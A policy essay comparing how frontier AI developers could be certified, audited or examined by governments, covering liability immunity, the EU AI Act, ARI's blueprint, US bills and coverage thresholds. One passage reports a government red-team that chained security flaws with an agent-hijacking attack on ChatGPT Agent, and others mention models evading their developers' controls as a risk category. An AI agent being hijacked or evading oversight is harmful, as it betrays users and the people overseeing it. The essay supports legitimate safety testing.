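A certificate for a model is more informative than one for a company, but it expires much sooner because a company's certificate stays valid when its models are updated. If a verifier needs two months to test a model after its release and the developer replaces the model after six, the certificate covers only the last four months of the model's life. Testing before release would close that gap but delay the release. Long terms don't solve the problem either, because capabilities may grow a lot before a certificate expires. If time horizons (the length of tasks models can complete) kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, they would grow about a thousandfold during the three years of an ISO certificate.

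The timing of certification matters more when it brings legal protection. Suppose the first version of SB 813 had become law, and a verifier certified a model on March 1. On April 10 the developer lets the model control customers' computers. On April 20 it wipes a hospital's records, and a patient gets the wrong treatment as a result. The certificate would protect the developer only if the April 10 change was too small to require a new one. Lawyers for both sides would argue about where the verifier had set that threshold, and the developer wouldn't have the legal certainty it had paid for.

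The AI Act partly addresses this problem. A developer needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, meaning a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the developer can have certain planned changes assessed at the start. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes to a medical device that uses AI, including how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

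Approving changes in advance should work well for software that reads X-rays and learns from more X-rays. It is harder for a frontier developer, which often can't predict what its next model will be able to do. The developer could still get advance approval for small changes, such as a stricter filter or a faster version of the same model, if it reran an agreed set of tests each time. A new model or a powerful new tool would need a new certificate.

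Certificates that lapse automatically when their assumptions fail would also help, but most of the monitoring they need has not been built. For now, a fixed term of several years suits a certificate for a developer's governance, while a certificate for a model's safety should last no longer than the version it describes.

### Does legal protection reward safety?

The Judiciary Committee's staff thought that immunity would reward companies for obtaining a certificate and then doing nothing more. In their example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the original bill, the pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The company would also have had a reason not to investigate the problems, because knowing about them might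 make its conduct look intentional.

Some invented figures show how the incentive changes. A developer faces a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million judgment, an expected cost of $5 million a year. A new safeguard that the verifier's standard doesn't require would cost $1 million a year and halve the chance of a judgment.

| Protection for certified developers | Expected liability without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Yearly saving, before the safeguard's cost |
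|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| A presumption that defeats half of the claims that would otherwise succeed | $2.5 million | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
| Full immunity | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Without protection from lawsuits, or with the presumption, the safeguard saves the developer more than it costs. With full immunity, the risk of lawsuits gives the developer no financial reason to buy it. The certificate itself would be worth up to $5 million a year, and would be worth the most to developers with the most dangerous models.

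Supporters can reply that the verifier should require the safeguard. The threat of a lawsuit is also an unreliable incentive. Judgments come years after the harm, and a large enough catastrophe would bankrupt the company before it had paid for the damage. A certifier can demand improvements before anyone gets hurt. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, the builder, the tester and the body that sets the standard are three separate entities, so a developer couldn't write an easy test for itself.

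That reply depends on the quality of the standard. A demanding standard could improve safety more than the distant prospect of a lawsuit does. But if the standard is weak or out of date, immunity removes the main legal pressure to do better, and verifiers who compete for clients may be tempted to keep the standard weak. Since nobody yet has a reliable standard for frontier safety, the public would lose more than it gained from full immunity.

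Milder forms of protection reduce the problem. A reply in the newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests either giving developers only a rebuttable presumption for harms above a certain size, or making them liable retroactively if a harm was bad enough for them to lose their certificate. Another option is the design of Ohio's 2018 law on data breaches, which gives a business a defense if its security program reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, but requires it to show in court that it followed the program. A certificate would help as evidence, but the defense depends on what the business did.

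Weaker protection also gives developers less reason to volunteer. An essay in The Dispatch adds that the offer attracts developers only while the courts remain unpredictable. Once judges settle what counts as reasonable care, a careful developer has less to fear from a lawsuit and so gains less from a certificate.

California's enacted law is close to what the state's consumer lawyers wanted. They argued in 2025 that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards, and under the law an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit. That wording covers any audit a company has undergone, whether or not it did well, so an injured person could use a bad report against the developer. The law lets developers go without an audit, and careless ones have good reason to do so, though careful developers may still want one for their reputation or because customers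 ask for it.

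## The case for examination by government

Under the Illinois act and most certification schemes, a private firm checks the developer, and the developer usually picks the firm. Some critics want public officials to do this work instead, or at least to direct it. Officials don't depend on the developer for business, and a law can let them demand records or order a model off the market. They may also know things that private auditors can't. An examiner testing whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon has to recognize a correct answer, and governments classify much of the knowledge needed to do so. Anthropic has worked with the US nuclear weapons agency on such tests since 2024.

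Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and 19 other organizations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders on September 16, 2026. They asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026). They didn't ask for officials to carry out the audits, so government examiners may have less support than government standards do.

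### Examiners first, private verifiers later

ARI went further in its own plan a month earlier. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that train a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Each developer would publish a framework that deals with five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
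- offensive hacking
- automated AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations
- autonomy, including loss of control

A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle. It could relax a technical requirement if the science improved, but it could never accept a lower margin of safety than before. A developer can gain by making modest promises under the Illinois act, but it would gain little by doing so under this system because its framework would have to meet the regulator's standards.

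At first, the government would conduct every examination. One group of officials would test models. Another would examine how each company works, an approach based on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest US banks. ARI wants both because testing a model may show that a company ignored one of its own danger thresholds, while examining its practices may show that it never ran the test.

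Private verifiers (IVOs) would join later, one area of risk at a time, once an official had certified that enough qualified ones existed:

1. The government conducts all examinations.
2. The government and one IVO, which the developer chooses, both examine the developer.
3. Two IVOs examine the developer, which chooses one of them. The government assigns the other.

The IVOs would only check compliance. Officials would always judge whether a framework was adequate, and they would continue to conduct some of the examinations themselves so that they could tell good private work from bad. Passing would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

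ARI concedes that the government probably couldn't examine every developer continuously as the number of companies and models grows, because officials would lack capacity rather than competence. If 12 developers each needed a compliance examination and an adequacy assessment in all five areas twice a year, there would be 240 reviews a year. Even if IVOs took over nearly all the compliance work, officials would still have 120 adequacy assessments to do, and these are the harder half. The third phase would therefore relieve the government less than it first appears.

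Two other features affect proportionality. Developers would report every quarter, and within four business days of any material change, on how far they had automated their own research, which would give examiners some warning between reviews. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so lawmakers would have to decide whether the examinations had been worth the burden, with several years of results to consider.

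### What the European Commission can do

The EU already has part of such a system. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual US threshold, falls into this category. Developers can meet these duties by following the EU code. A company that doesn't sign the code, as Meta declined to do in 2025, must show that it complies in another way.

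Under the code, the developer assesses its own model and sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report is due by the time the model reaches the market, but a developer acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month.

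Developers must normally use outside testers too, if they can find qualified ones. They have to start looking early, for instance through a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If the search fails, they must take the lack of outside testing into account when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. Developers choose these testers themselves, so at this stage the EU relies on private checking about as much as Illinois does.

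The Commission's powers afterward are very different. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in three ways.

| Power | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Inspect | Demand documents and information. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, evaluate the model itself, with access to source code where necessary. It can appoint independent experts to do this. |
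| Restrict | Require the developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Charge up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing access or supplying misleading information |

For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be €600 million, about 200 times the most Illinois can seek for a repeat violation. The power to appoint experts also lets the Commission use people with skills its own staff lack, and these experts answer to officials instead of the developer.

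The Commission doesn't approve models in advance. It may receive the first full report on a model's dangers on the day customers start using the model, or three weeks later. It then has to read the report, decide that something is wrong, and gather enough evidence for a measure that would survive a court challenge.

### Informal vetoes in Washington

Federal officials in the United States also examine models, but with much less legal authority. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 its staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could use a computer for its customers. They found two security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over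 the session. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is good evidence that government testers can find dangers a leading developer has missed. It also shows the advantage of mixing specialists, since the attack needed knowledge of both ordinary hacking and AI. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with a reluctant company, because OpenAI had invited the testers in and wanted to fix what they found.

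The government's role has grown since then. In June 2026, the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In August, ARI wrote that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases" on unspecified criteria. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) likewise said that a bill requiring approval before release would formalize what the administration already does.

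An unwritten veto has most of the drawbacks of a formal one and few of its protections. A developer can't prepare for a test whose standard it doesn't know. The public can't tell whether officials held back a model because they found a danger or for some other reason, and nobody can check what they looked at before letting one through.

The administration has also sought public commitments. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that contained no dates. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence (SI) Force, formally adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. In early December the White House published the deadlines that the task force and the companies had agreed on. *White House says AI labs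 will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
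| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of directors to check compliance |

The audit deadline comes a year before the Illinois duty begins, so it may be clear fairly soon whether six large companies can all find auditors. But the pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The companies also hire the auditors themselves. The government sets the timetable but private firms do the examining, which is rather different from what ARI proposes.

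### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Two proposals from the first week of December would give the government legal control over model releases. Hashim and colleagues rank them, along with the revised FRONTIER Act, as the most serious frontier AI bills before Congress. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Officials would decide whether to grant approval, but would rely on IVOs for the testing. This fits what Schiff (2026) wrote in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, where he called independent monitors within the companies one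 of the most promising suggestions and wanted a law to require them everywhere.

The SAFE AI Act goes further toward examination by government officials. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas California's AB 1 would have the state assign third-party evaluators. The government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally and again before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

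The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities or what goes into building them, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research. No audit proposal gives outsiders comparable power. CAISI could make a company slow down when it is moving too fast to check its own work, whereas an auditor could only report the problem.

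*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, adds that the bill would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger protections. Maloy, a Utah Republican, makes a milder version of the argument, that companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before their AI is widely used.

The draft's obvious weakness is its timetable. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, though emergency orders would be available almost at once. At the pace METR reported, models' time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, becoming 32 times longer. For most of that period, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to halt a dangerous model but would have no evaluators inside the company to identify one.

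A lighter option would give officials information and leave the decisions to companies. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track to what extent AI systems research and develop their successors. The monitoring would cost developers little. Its results could help Congress decide whether the stronger powers are needed, but it wouldn't stop any AI development in the meantime.

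### A gate before release, or review alongside it

A government can require approval before a model goes on the market, or it can let the developer release the model while officials keep watching and can step in. The EU takes the second approach. A House bill would do the same, letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senate negotiators have wanted a power to block unsafe models and a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

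If a developer skips its promised biology test in February 2028, the audit report in Illinois reveals the omission eleven months later. In the EU, the AI Office receives a model report at about the time of release, may notice that the test is missing, and could restrict the model after some weeks or months of questions. With a gate, the examiners ask for the test result, and customers can't use the model until the company has produced it.

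Those weeks matter more if nobody can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it the same day. If the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can copy them, and an order to withdraw the model won't bring the copies back. The only government review that could then prevent the harm is one the model must pass before release.

A rule that models need approval before release would also require the company to persuade officials that its model is safe enough, whereas under the EU system the Commission must build a case against a model that people already use and like. The company would then have a strong reason to hand over evidence quickly. This seems the more natural arrangement, at least where the possible harm is very large, because developers know far more about their models than officials do.

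But a one-time approval goes out of date when the developer changes the product. Requiring approval only before public release also does nothing about internal testing, the source of the Hugging Face break-in. The SAFE AI Act is meant to close this gap by requiring tests before internal use. That helps only if the tests themselves are safe, because a company has to run a model to find out what it can do.

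Officials could require approval in advance only for irreversible steps, such as publishing the weights of a model with strong biological skills, and for the first internal use of a much more capable model. Ordinary updates would be left to continuing review. This would limit delays to where they do the most good, and examiners wouldn't spend time approving small changes. Officials would still have to decide in advance which changes count as small.

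### When the deadline passes first

Examiners will sometimes be late. Suppose the government has two teams, each review takes 60 days, and developers submit ten models a year. Together the teams have 730 days a year and need 600, so on average they can keep up. But companies often release models close together to match their rivals. If four submit in the same week, the last two wait about 120 days for an answer. At the pace METR has measured, the best models' time horizons would roughly double in that time.

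Legislators then have to decide whether a company may go ahead if its review is late. US merger law comes close to allowing this. Companies planning a large merger must normally notify the government and wait 30 days. If officials do nothing in that time, the companies can merge, but officials can extend the wait by asking for more information.

Until 2016, a manufacturer could generally start producing a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency hadn't acted within 90 days. Congress then required manufacturers to wait for the agency's decision. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2023 that the agency had finished less than a tenth of its reviews on time. The change stopped chemicals from reaching the market without a decision, but it also meant that the agency's shortage of staff delayed companies.

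Approving a model by default when its review is late creates bad incentives, and so does refusing it. If the default is approval, a developer gains by answering questions slowly, and an overworked agency will let through models it hasn't examined. If the default is refusal, the agency has less reason to hurry, and pressure from companies and politicians will build until someone approves a model before the review is finished.

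Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order to halt a model takes effect immediately but lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it. Even if the government asks, the order lapses after a fixed period if the court hasn't ruled. But when a developer and its examiners disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI wants development or deployment to stop until they resolve the dispute. The blueprint sets no time limit on such disputes, so a slow examiner could hold up a developer indefinitely, which gives examiners a lot of power.

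The merger rule seems a better starting point for most releases. A developer could go ahead after perhaps 45 days unless the examiners had described a specific unresolved danger in writing, and the countdown would pause while the developer owed them evidence. But if a company plans to publish a model's weights, it should probably not be allowed to go ahead when the review is late, because officials couldn't correct a mistake afterward.

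The SI Force deadlines avoid this problem only because a company doesn't have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. It can hire an auditor on December 31 and release a model on January 2.

### Staff and political pressure

Governments would have to hire examiners from the same small group of experts as private auditors. The general US federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000 a year, far below what leading AI companies pay experienced researchers. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which would narrow the gap but not close it. Still, some good people will take less money for public work. Britain's AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI early on.

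Examiners also have to get companies to act on what they find. ARI's model is bank supervision, and the Federal Reserve's record there is mixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks. They had years of access and legal power over the bank, but they used that power too slowly. The Fed's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems and hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them. Silicon Valley Bank was, however, smaller than the giant banks whose supervision ARI wants to copy.

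Political pressure is the more distinctive risk. A government that buys AI for its armed forces and wants to stay ahead of China may not welcome a warning that would delay a leading American model. It might also hold back a model to punish a company it dislikes. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November 2026, described staff at the federal testing center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, reporting informally to a White House office. The center is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. The story doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result, but it shows how easily the people who run such a center can lose their political independence.

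The Great American AI Act would write the center into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). This would make the center harder to abolish but would do little to protect it from a Secretary who wanted a particular answer. Published standards, written reasons and court review would be more useful. ARI's blueprint includes some of these safeguards for emergency orders. Only senior officials in named posts could issue such an order, and a court could extend it only on substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

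Private auditors have a fairly predictable bias toward the clients who pay them, while the bias of government examiners is harder to allow for because it can change with an election. This is a reason to keep some private reviewers even where officials make the final decision, since a large gap between their reports would at least prompt someone to ask why. Under ARI's blueprint, the federal regulator would review any such gap and could reexamine the company.

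### The industry's objections

Supporters of private verifiers say government rules will always be behind. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues, in a statement published by Capitol Releases, that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work." He prefers competing verifiers who answer for real-world outcomes. ARI's standards wouldn't be frozen, because the regulator would revise them regularly, though even yearly revisions would be slow for this technology. Catastrophes are also too rare to be used to judge verifiers. Freedman's alternative depends on a market of good verifiers, while ARI designed its plan to work even if that market never develops.

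Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block a model, but only to prevent severe, imminent harm. It confirmed in October 2026 that it had circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), officials could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would report such a risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

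A narrow power protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which is a reasonable aim given how the administration has used its informal power. But the word "imminent" creates a difficulty, because an examiner might show that a model gives real help to people who want to make a pathogen without being able to show that anyone is about to use it. Hashim (2026) says in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after the backlash.

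An older objection is that licensing protects large companies from competition. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, argued in 2023 that some large companies would rather not compete with open-source AI and that licensing would crush innovation. ARI's $100 million threshold addresses this objection for small firms, but not for a well-funded developer that publishes its weights. Such a developer would face the strictest gate because nobody can recall its models. That burden reflects a real difference in risk, but it would fall on the companies that do most to spread the technology beyond a few owners.

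Other companies are less hostile to federal examiners than one might expect. OpenAI's Chris Lehane, for example, would leave highly technical reviews to them. Developers already face unwritten vetoes, so a statutory veto with a published standard, a deadline and a right of appeal could be a lighter burden, even if it gave officials more power on paper.

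## Which developers should be covered, and by how many regimes

An audit could occupy most of a start-up's safety team for weeks but would be a very small burden for a company with $20 billion in revenue. Lawmakers therefore limit audit duties to developers above a threshold. Most laws base the threshold on size because danger, the ideal criterion, is hard to measure. The largest developers exceed every threshold and may owe similar duties to Illinois, the US federal government and the EU.

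### The thresholds compared

| Law or bill | Operations used to train a model | Size of the developer | Main outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | Yearly compliance audit |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" tier | More than 10^26 | Over the past 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development | Yearly compliance audit |
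| FRONTIER Act, "very large" tier | More than 10^26 | Over the past 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development | The same audit, plus continuous review |
| California's AB 1 | 10^25 | $100 million a year in spending on frontier research | Evaluators assigned by the state |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption | None | Outside testers and the European Commission |

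The FRONTIER Act figures come from the July 2026 text, and the revision that Trahan's office summarized in November may change them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the July bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

Illinois copied its thresholds from California's SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company to cover the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, in the same round of changes that removed the audits. The $500 million figure is therefore partly a political concession and a weak indicator of where the danger begins.

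Four invented developers show how much the choice of threshold matters. The table assumes that most of their AI spending counts as frontier research.

| Developer | Illinois audit? | FRONTIER Act audit? | AB 1 evaluators? | EU duties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market leader: $20 billion in yearly revenue, $15 billion in yearly AI spending, largest model 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes, plus continuous review | Yes | Yes |
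| Mid-sized company: $200 million in revenue, $600 million in spending, largest model 2 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lab without products: no revenue, $2 billion in spending, largest model 2 × 10^26 | No | No | Yes | Once it puts the model on the EU market |
| Efficient company: $2 billion in revenue, $1.5 billion in spending, largest model 6 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Everyone agrees that the market leader should be covered. The other three developers matter more in choosing a threshold, and two of them would not be subject to either the Illinois audit or the federal one.

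### What each measure catches and misses

A developer can estimate the computing power it will use before training begins, so a law based on that measure can apply before anyone knows what the model can do. A computing-power threshold also excludes most small companies without an explicit exemption. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million. At 10^25 operations, the cost is about $14 million, which many start-ups could raise, so AB 1 relies much more on its spending test to exclude them.

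But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million. That run took roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, below every threshold in the table, yet V3 competed with leading American models. Developers can also cheaply give a small model much of a larger one's ability by training it on the larger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million to make. The amended version uses only the threshold of 10^26 operations.

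Revenue shows whether a company can afford an audit but almost nothing about risk, and a revenue test can be slow to cover a fast-growing developer. If a developer earned $300 million in 2027 and $3 billion in 2028, it would not count as large in Illinois until January 2029, and its audit duty would begin about three months later. The FRONTIER Act would cover such a company sooner because it uses rolling 36-month totals that developers recalculate every month. Both laws count affiliates' revenue, so a company can't avoid coverage by moving its lab into a subsidiary.

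A revenue threshold also misses rich labs that don't sell anything. The June draft of the Great American AI Act exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, even from basic duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The July bill, which *Congress moves at tech pace* credits with fixing this, does so only partially. A lab with no revenue would now owe transparency and incident reports, and the government could order it to halt a dangerous model. It would still be exempt from the audit however much it spent, because the "large" tier requires revenue as well as spending.

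Spending on AI development tracks the risky activity more closely than revenue does, but it is open to dispute because a company has to decide which salaries, chips and buildings count. The U.S. House of Representatives bill closes one loophole by counting spending regardless of how the company's accountants record it. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a company just below the threshold could become subject to audits by spending more on safety. With the threshold at $1 billion, this probably won't change companies' behavior much.

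A proposed ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, avoids relying on any one measure. A company would meet its size test by satisfying two of four conditions:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI products

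The invented lab without products would probably meet this test through its capital and its research spending.

Tested capability would be the best measure in principle, because it concerns the danger itself. But somebody has to test a model to find out whether the law covers its developer. Tests are also unreliable, and a company that wanted to avoid an audit would have little reason to test thoroughly. It seems more workable to have a low computing threshold trigger a short screening by outsiders, and to require regular audits only for developers whose models show dangerous abilities.

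The EU already combines the two measures. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations if it is as capable as models above that threshold, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. This is better than a fixed threshold if the Commission has enough staff to identify the exceptions.

### Covered developers with uncovered models

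In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and wrote that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

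Anthropic will almost certainly still have to hire an auditor in 2028 under the Illinois law. A company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model above 10^26 operations, and a large one if its revenue exceeds $500 million. "Most" implies that Anthropic has trained at least one such model, and its revenue is far above the threshold.

However, the auditor may have much less to examine than the public expects. Illinois requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and it defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models. If Anthropic trained its next flagship with 8 × 10^25 operations, the act would still cover the company, but the model would have used too little compute to count as a frontier model. Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a transparency report for it, so an auditor would have no deviation to record.

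A developer's own framework can bring such models back within the audit's scope. If the developer promises in its framework to test every model with certain abilities, however it was trained, the auditor can probably check that promise, since the act requires the developer to follow its framework. But the developer could later limit the promise to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that set this limit from the start would never have to give reasons for it.

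Whether a model is covered also depends on which computing the developer counts. Latham & Watkins explain that the Illinois total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model with 7 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 4 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore totals 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. It is less clear whether a developer must count the computing that a larger model used to produce training examples. Unless Anthropic counts computing as the act does, Kaplan's statement does not show how many Claude models fall outside the act.

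A company whose models all stay below the computing threshold has no obligations under the act, even if it earns $50 billion a year. This may become common if the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If it fell by 80% a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations today would take 2 × 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. At that rate, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would offset the decline for only about 17 months.

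Thresholds therefore need regular adjustment, and most of these laws make that difficult. An early version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General change the threshold, but legislators removed that power, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*. The July FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out. Yet the bill tells officials to consider advances in algorithms when they review the thresholds, and those advances are mainly a reason to lower them.

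### Small and open-weight developers

Under the Illinois act, a developer that trains a frontier model but earns $500 million or less must still report critical safety incidents and publish a basic transparency report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It doesn't have to adopt a framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk or hire an auditor.

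That exemption is reasonable for most small companies, but it leaves a gap when a small company has a powerful model, especially if the company publishes the weights. Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and lets anyone download it. Illinois residents would learn which languages the model supports but might never learn whether anyone had tested it for help with biological weapons. By the time the start-up grew large enough to require an audit, people could have made thousands of copies of the model.

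The US thresholds don't specifically exempt open-weight developers. The EU excuses some open-source developers from paperwork, but not those whose models pose a systemic risk. A revenue test still favors open-weight developers, because a company that gives its model away usually earns less from it than one that charges for access. The test can therefore exempt the developers whose mistakes are hardest to reverse, since they can't recall model weights once they've released them.

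Extending the yearly audit to all of them would be heavy-handed. A small developer may release one large model and then nothing for two years, and a second audit of the same committees would add little. It would be more proportionate to require one outside test of dangerous abilities before a company publishes the weights of any model above the computing threshold, whatever the company's revenue. The testers should also try to remove the model's safeguards, since some people who download it will try to do the same.

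Most people who fine-tune a downloaded model fall below any sensible threshold. Someone can do this for a few thousand dollars, and no government could audit everyone who does. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This spares almost all hobbyists and small firms, but it also means the original developer's tests may be the only ones anyone runs.

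### One company, several reviews

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and left state laws in place. In one year, a leading developer that also followed the EU code might go through:

- one compliance audit for Illinois
- one compliance audit for the federal government
- two reports from its independent verification organization
- one assessment of its own framework for the EU
- two updates to its EU report on its most capable model

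California could add to these seven reviews. Besides AB 1's evaluators, developers could face independent verifiers under SB 27, a bill from State Senator Josh Becker. According to Newsweek, the bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing resources between risk mitigation, research and serving customers, and the verifiers would have to check those reports.

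Only some of this is duplication. The Illinois and federal compliance audits would address nearly the same question about nearly the same document. The verification organization judges adequacy instead, and the developer does most of the work in the EU assessments. If Illinois accepted the federal audit, the number of reviews would fall from seven to six.

Sharing evidence among reviewers could save more than dropping one of the reviews. Every reviewer will want to know who approved a release, what the biological tests found and whether the security controls worked. A developer could prepare that evidence once, and one auditor could verify it for all the governments, each of which would apply its own standard.

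### Recognition and pre-emption

Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as substantially equivalent to the state's standard, and a developer that complies with it then counts as complying with the Illinois standard. California allows something similar only for its incident reporting rules. Latham & Watkins think future federal rules on audits, incidents and risk assessments could qualify. The voluntary federal review created by an executive order in June 2026 seems unlikely to qualify because it doesn't require a yearly audit.

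The Illinois provision covers only federal standards, so a company gets no credit for work it has done for the EU. The state stays in control because its agency can refuse to designate a weak federal rule. Pre-emption takes that choice away, because the federal law overrides state laws even if it is less strict.

Congress has considered several proposals to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry, civil society and labor groups opposed the June 2026 draft, which would override state laws on model development for three years. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override's scope but dropped its time limit. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations"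 on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases of AI. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and help enforce the federal law.

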